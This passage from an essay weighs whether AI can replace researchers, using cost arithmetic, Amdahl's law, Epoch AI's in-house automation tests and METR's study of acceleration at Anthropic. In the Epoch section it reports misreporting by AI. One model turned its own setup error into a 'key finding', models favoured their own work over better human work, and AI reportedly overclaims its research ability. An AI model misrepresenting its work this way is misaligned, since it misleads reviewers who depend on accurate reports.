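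Later rungs of the ladder could inherit the same bias, because if the initial graders prefer a certain style, the systems they approve will probably prefer it too. Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several systems and trusting the answers on which they agree. But models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, as four leading models did on the chemistry questions. In an interview for Forethought, a research organisation, Fin Moorhouse was also sceptical that such repeated self-evaluation would work well enough. Dai worries that if AI seemed to improve at philosophy without actually improving, many more people would trust it, and it could be hard to persuade them to stop.

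Carl Shulman has proposed a way to rely less on graders' taste. Developers would train systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test these systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked and a pleasing style doesn't help, and then use the system that does best for philosophical questions. But an approach that succeeds in those fields might still fail in ethics, where a careful reasoner who starts from bad intuitions can end up with a consistent set of mistakes.

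## What it takes to substitute for a researcher

Claude did most of the work on the article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, while Goldstein chose the thesis and corrected the errors. Whether that counts as substituting for a philosopher depends on whether AI has to replace a person's work on one task, a person in a role, or the people who produce a field's output.

### A task, a role and a field's output

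AI replaces a person at a task if whoever needs the result accepts the AI's version and nobody has to redo it. It replaces a person in a role if the employer no longer needs that person for anything, including choosing the tasks and noticing what has gone wrong. It replaces a field's researchers if the field would advance as much without them.

AI can take over most of someone's tasks without replacing the person. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work of AI researchers into over sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. At 5, AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At 4, AI does most of the task, but a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. If all of a researcher's tasks reached 4, the researcher would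 still have a job, though a very different one.

A role can also disappear before AI can do all its tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of the main findings, which AI systems may not need if they can inform one another in other ways. AI might even make progress by methods quite unlike those of human researchers, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what mattered.

Tests of AI usually measure performance on tasks rather than whole jobs. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes a test in which experts compared work by people and by AI without knowing whose it was, and preferred the people's work only narrowly. The author still doubted that AI would soon replace whole jobs, because jobs combine many tasks. A professor, for example, teaches, does research, supports students and fills out annual reports.

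AI can greatly change a field's output without anyone losing their job. AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, but mathematicians chose most of the problems and are still working to understand the proofs. So the sceptic's claim that AI cannot substitute for researchers is already false for many tasks, but much more plausible for whole roles.

### What a success costs

Some simple arithmetic shows when low cost can make up for weak ideas, which premise 3 says is impossible.

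Suppose that each attempt at a problem costs a, checking it costs c, and a fraction p of attempts succeed. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so it costs

(a + c) / p.

In the table, the unit is the cost of one attempt by a person, who succeeds half the time. The AI in the second row costs a thousandth as much per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts.

| Who makes the attempts | Cost of an attempt | Cost of a check | Chance of success | Cost per success |
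|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 0 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| AI | 0.001 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 0.1 | 1 in 2 | 2.2 |
| AI | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 101 |
| AI at a thirteenth of the price | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 100.1 |
| AI with better ideas | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 2.0 |

When checking is free, the AI costs half as much per success as the person, although its attempts are 500 times less likely to work. When each check costs a tenth as much as a person's attempt, the AI costs about 46 times as much per success as the person. If a person's attempt takes a month, a check of that size takes about two working days. The AI would break even with the person only if a check took about ten minutes. A proof checker can often finish in that time, but an experiment on living cells takes longer.

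Once checking makes up most of the cost, cheaper AI hardly helps. Epoch AI found that AI prices are falling 13-fold a year, but a cut of that size would lower the cost per success in the table by less than 1%. Better ideas would help far more: if the AI succeeded once in 20 attempts, it would again be slightly cheaper than the person.

A rough filter can also make up for an AI's weak ideas. Suppose one of 1,000 attempts is right, and a free test passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. About 11 attempts pass, including the right one. The 1,000 attempts cost 1 in total and careful checks of the 11 cost 1.1, so a success costs 2.1. Simulations can act as such a filter, as in the search for metal complexes. A second AI model used as the filter might pass far more than 1% of the wrong answers if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

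The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 1,000 attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. But an AI that always solves one problem in 1,000 and never solves the others has the same average success rate, and repeating its attempts at the others wastes money. If a proof requires a definition that the system can't produce, the chance of success is practically zero, and no price cut would make the attempts worthwhile.

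So low cost makes up for weak ideas only where checking is quick and each attempt has some chance of success. Premise 3 is false for research that meets both conditions, including a good deal of mathematics. The premise remains plausible where each check takes a person days or a laboratory months.

### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Cheap results may still arrive slowly. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 20.8 days, so it is about 4.8 times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction f of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes

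1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast AI would make this project only 5 times as fast. It would help more to widen the range of work that AI can do. If AI did 95% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project would be about 17 times as fast.

The gain in output depends on what fills the remaining 20 days. If the researcher is mostly waiting for cells to grow, they can run many projects at once, and a laboratory's output could rise by much more than 4.8 times. If all 20 days require the researcher's attention, they can handle at most five times as many projects as before. That would still let a field produce as much as it does now with a fifth of the people, even if AI took over no one's role completely.

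The formula assumes a fixed mix of work, but people can change the mix. In a July note for METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, Thomas Kwa considers what it would mean for Anthropic's researchers to produce eight times as much code. Suppose coding used to take half their time. If code were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of useful code. So an eightfold increase means either that researchers are using extra code in place of other work or that much of the code is wasted. In a standard economic model that allows such replacement, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

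That figure assumes that the new code is as good as the old, and Kwa acknowledges that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reader commented that AI made it cheaper to test product ideas, but that good ones turned up about as often as before. This suggests that extra code may be worth less than the model implies.

### Meeting an employer's standard

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could take over its own work. In the October round, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the criteria they would apply to an employee, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every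 piece of the work if an employee had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. Mistakes like this make checking more work, because the reviewer has to examine the experiment's setup as well as the report's conclusions.

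In November, Epoch tested six newer or competing models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

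Relying on first attempts weakens the argument from low cost, because a system gains nothing from being able to afford 1,000 attempts if it stops after one. A harness could make it continue, but a person or system would then have to choose the best attempt. The models were poor at this kind of choice, since they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch reached a similar result in a separate test of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, and the newsletter version adds that AI "will claim otherwise".

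These tests come from one organisation, whose staff set the standard, and some criteria concern matters such as its house style for charts. The models may be meeting the easier criteria, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that AI can do 82% of the work. But new employees' drafts often need revision too.

The headline result also partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will fail every remaining task until none are left. The number of tasks Epoch removes would be a better measure of how far AI is replacing its staff.

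### A doubling at one company

Much of AI research suits AI systems because researchers can try a new training method on a small model and measure the result. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining data inside Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees, which gave METR unusually good access to evidence about how much this helps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

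The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other reasonable methods give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

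METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if AI did its part of the work 100 times faster, that part would be only a little over 40% of the total.

Raising progress by a factor of 1.7 would take a larger increase in researchers' productivity, because progress also depends on how many experiments the company's computers can run. If people's work and computing mattered equally, in the same kind of economic model that Kwa used, people would have to work about three times as fast. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar distinction in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses a survey of staff at Anthropic, the company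 that developed Mythos, an AI model. Redwood complains that the survey was "mostly capturing vibes" and had no clear connection to any particular measure of productivity.

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". So the company may have nearly doubled its rate of progress while AI took over many of its researchers' tasks but not their roles.

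Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index also consists of tasks with clear answers, where making many quick attempts should help the most. A similar doubling on less well-defined problems would be much stronger evidence against premise 3.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also reports a pilot that was more controlled but much smaller. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The random assignment makes it unlikely that better programmers chose the better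 model. But nobody worked without AI, and a script's running time is very easy to check.

### Hours saved and hypotheses waiting

Most scientific results take longer to check than a script takes to run. Suppose AI saves a scientist seven hours in a 40-hour week. The same work now takes 33 hours, so the scientist is working about 1.2 times as fast. But if the scientist spends the spare hours thinking of more hypotheses, and the laboratory can't test them any faster, the backlog of untested hypotheses grows.

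Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. The paper draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers.

A longer backlog of hypotheses can help a laboratory, but only if the extra choice leads to better tests. Suppose a laboratory thinks of five hypotheses a month and can test four. If AI raises the five to ten, the backlog grows by 72 a year instead of 12, but the laboratory still tests only four a month. If one in ten of its tested hypotheses used to be right and AI's ranking raises this to one in five, the laboratory makes twice as many discoveries with the same equipment.

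People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at estimating the effect. METR (2026) argued for putting little weight on a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report, partly because it is hard to get well-calibrated answers.

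Speed also differs from value. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast, but their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. This gap makes sense if people use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A scientist who produces five extra charts in an hour has saved a lot of time by one measure, but may have learned nothing from them.

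Gains for individual researchers may not add up to an equal gain for their field. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research papers that relied on AI. They found that using AI tools was associated with greater impact for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics across science. Much of the research they studied predates today's agents, and scientists who adopted AI early may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. Still, the finding is a reason not to measure a field's output by counting papers. If AI draws researchers towards questions with plenty of data, they could publish more and leave more of the subject unexplored.

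### Three positions and what they predict

Bouchard thinks that AI can't fully replace researchers until it learns as efficiently as people do. If so, AI should take over many tasks but leave people in most roles, particularly in fields that change too fast for earlier training to be a good guide. The overall speed-up should level off as the work that still needs people takes up more of the time. Scores on open-ended tasks like Epoch's should also stall while scores on well-defined ones approach 100%. Bouchard's view would be wrong if AI took over a whole research role while still needing many more examples than a person does.

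The opposite view is that weaker learning is enough at sufficient scale. If so, roles should disappear roughly in order of how easily people can check the work, with parts of mathematics and AI research going early and philosophy late. Some people expect this very soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research there is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems.) Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in its study of Anthropic.

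These extrapolations rest on a short period of data, and they assume that the remaining work resembles the work AI has already sped up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the part a sceptic would most want to read.

The two views may also be harder to tell apart than they seem. If systems that learn inefficiently can automate AI research, they might build a system that learns as well as people do. Full substitution in other fields would then arrive only with human-level learning, as Bouchard expects, but systems with weaker learning would have produced it.

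A third view is that people will keep supplying the concepts while AI does most of the rest. James Manyika takes a related position in *A new era of discovery*, where he describes AI as a powerful tool to assist scientists, not replace them. Goldstein's article fits this division of labour fairly well. If this view is right, teams of people and AI will keep doing better than AI alone, and a field's progress will depend on how many people in it have good ideas about what to study.

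Chess is a discouraging precedent. For some years after computers beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the person had little left to add. Research is much broader than chess, and people also decide what it is for, so the same thing needn't happen. An extension of METR's design could test whether it does. Researchers would give the same open problems to AI alone, to AI with a specialist who may only suggest concepts, and to AI with a specialist who may only check the work. If the concepts improved the results more than the checking, and continued to with each new model, people would still be supplying something that AI lacked. If the checking helped more, AI would mainly be lacking in its ability to judge ideas.
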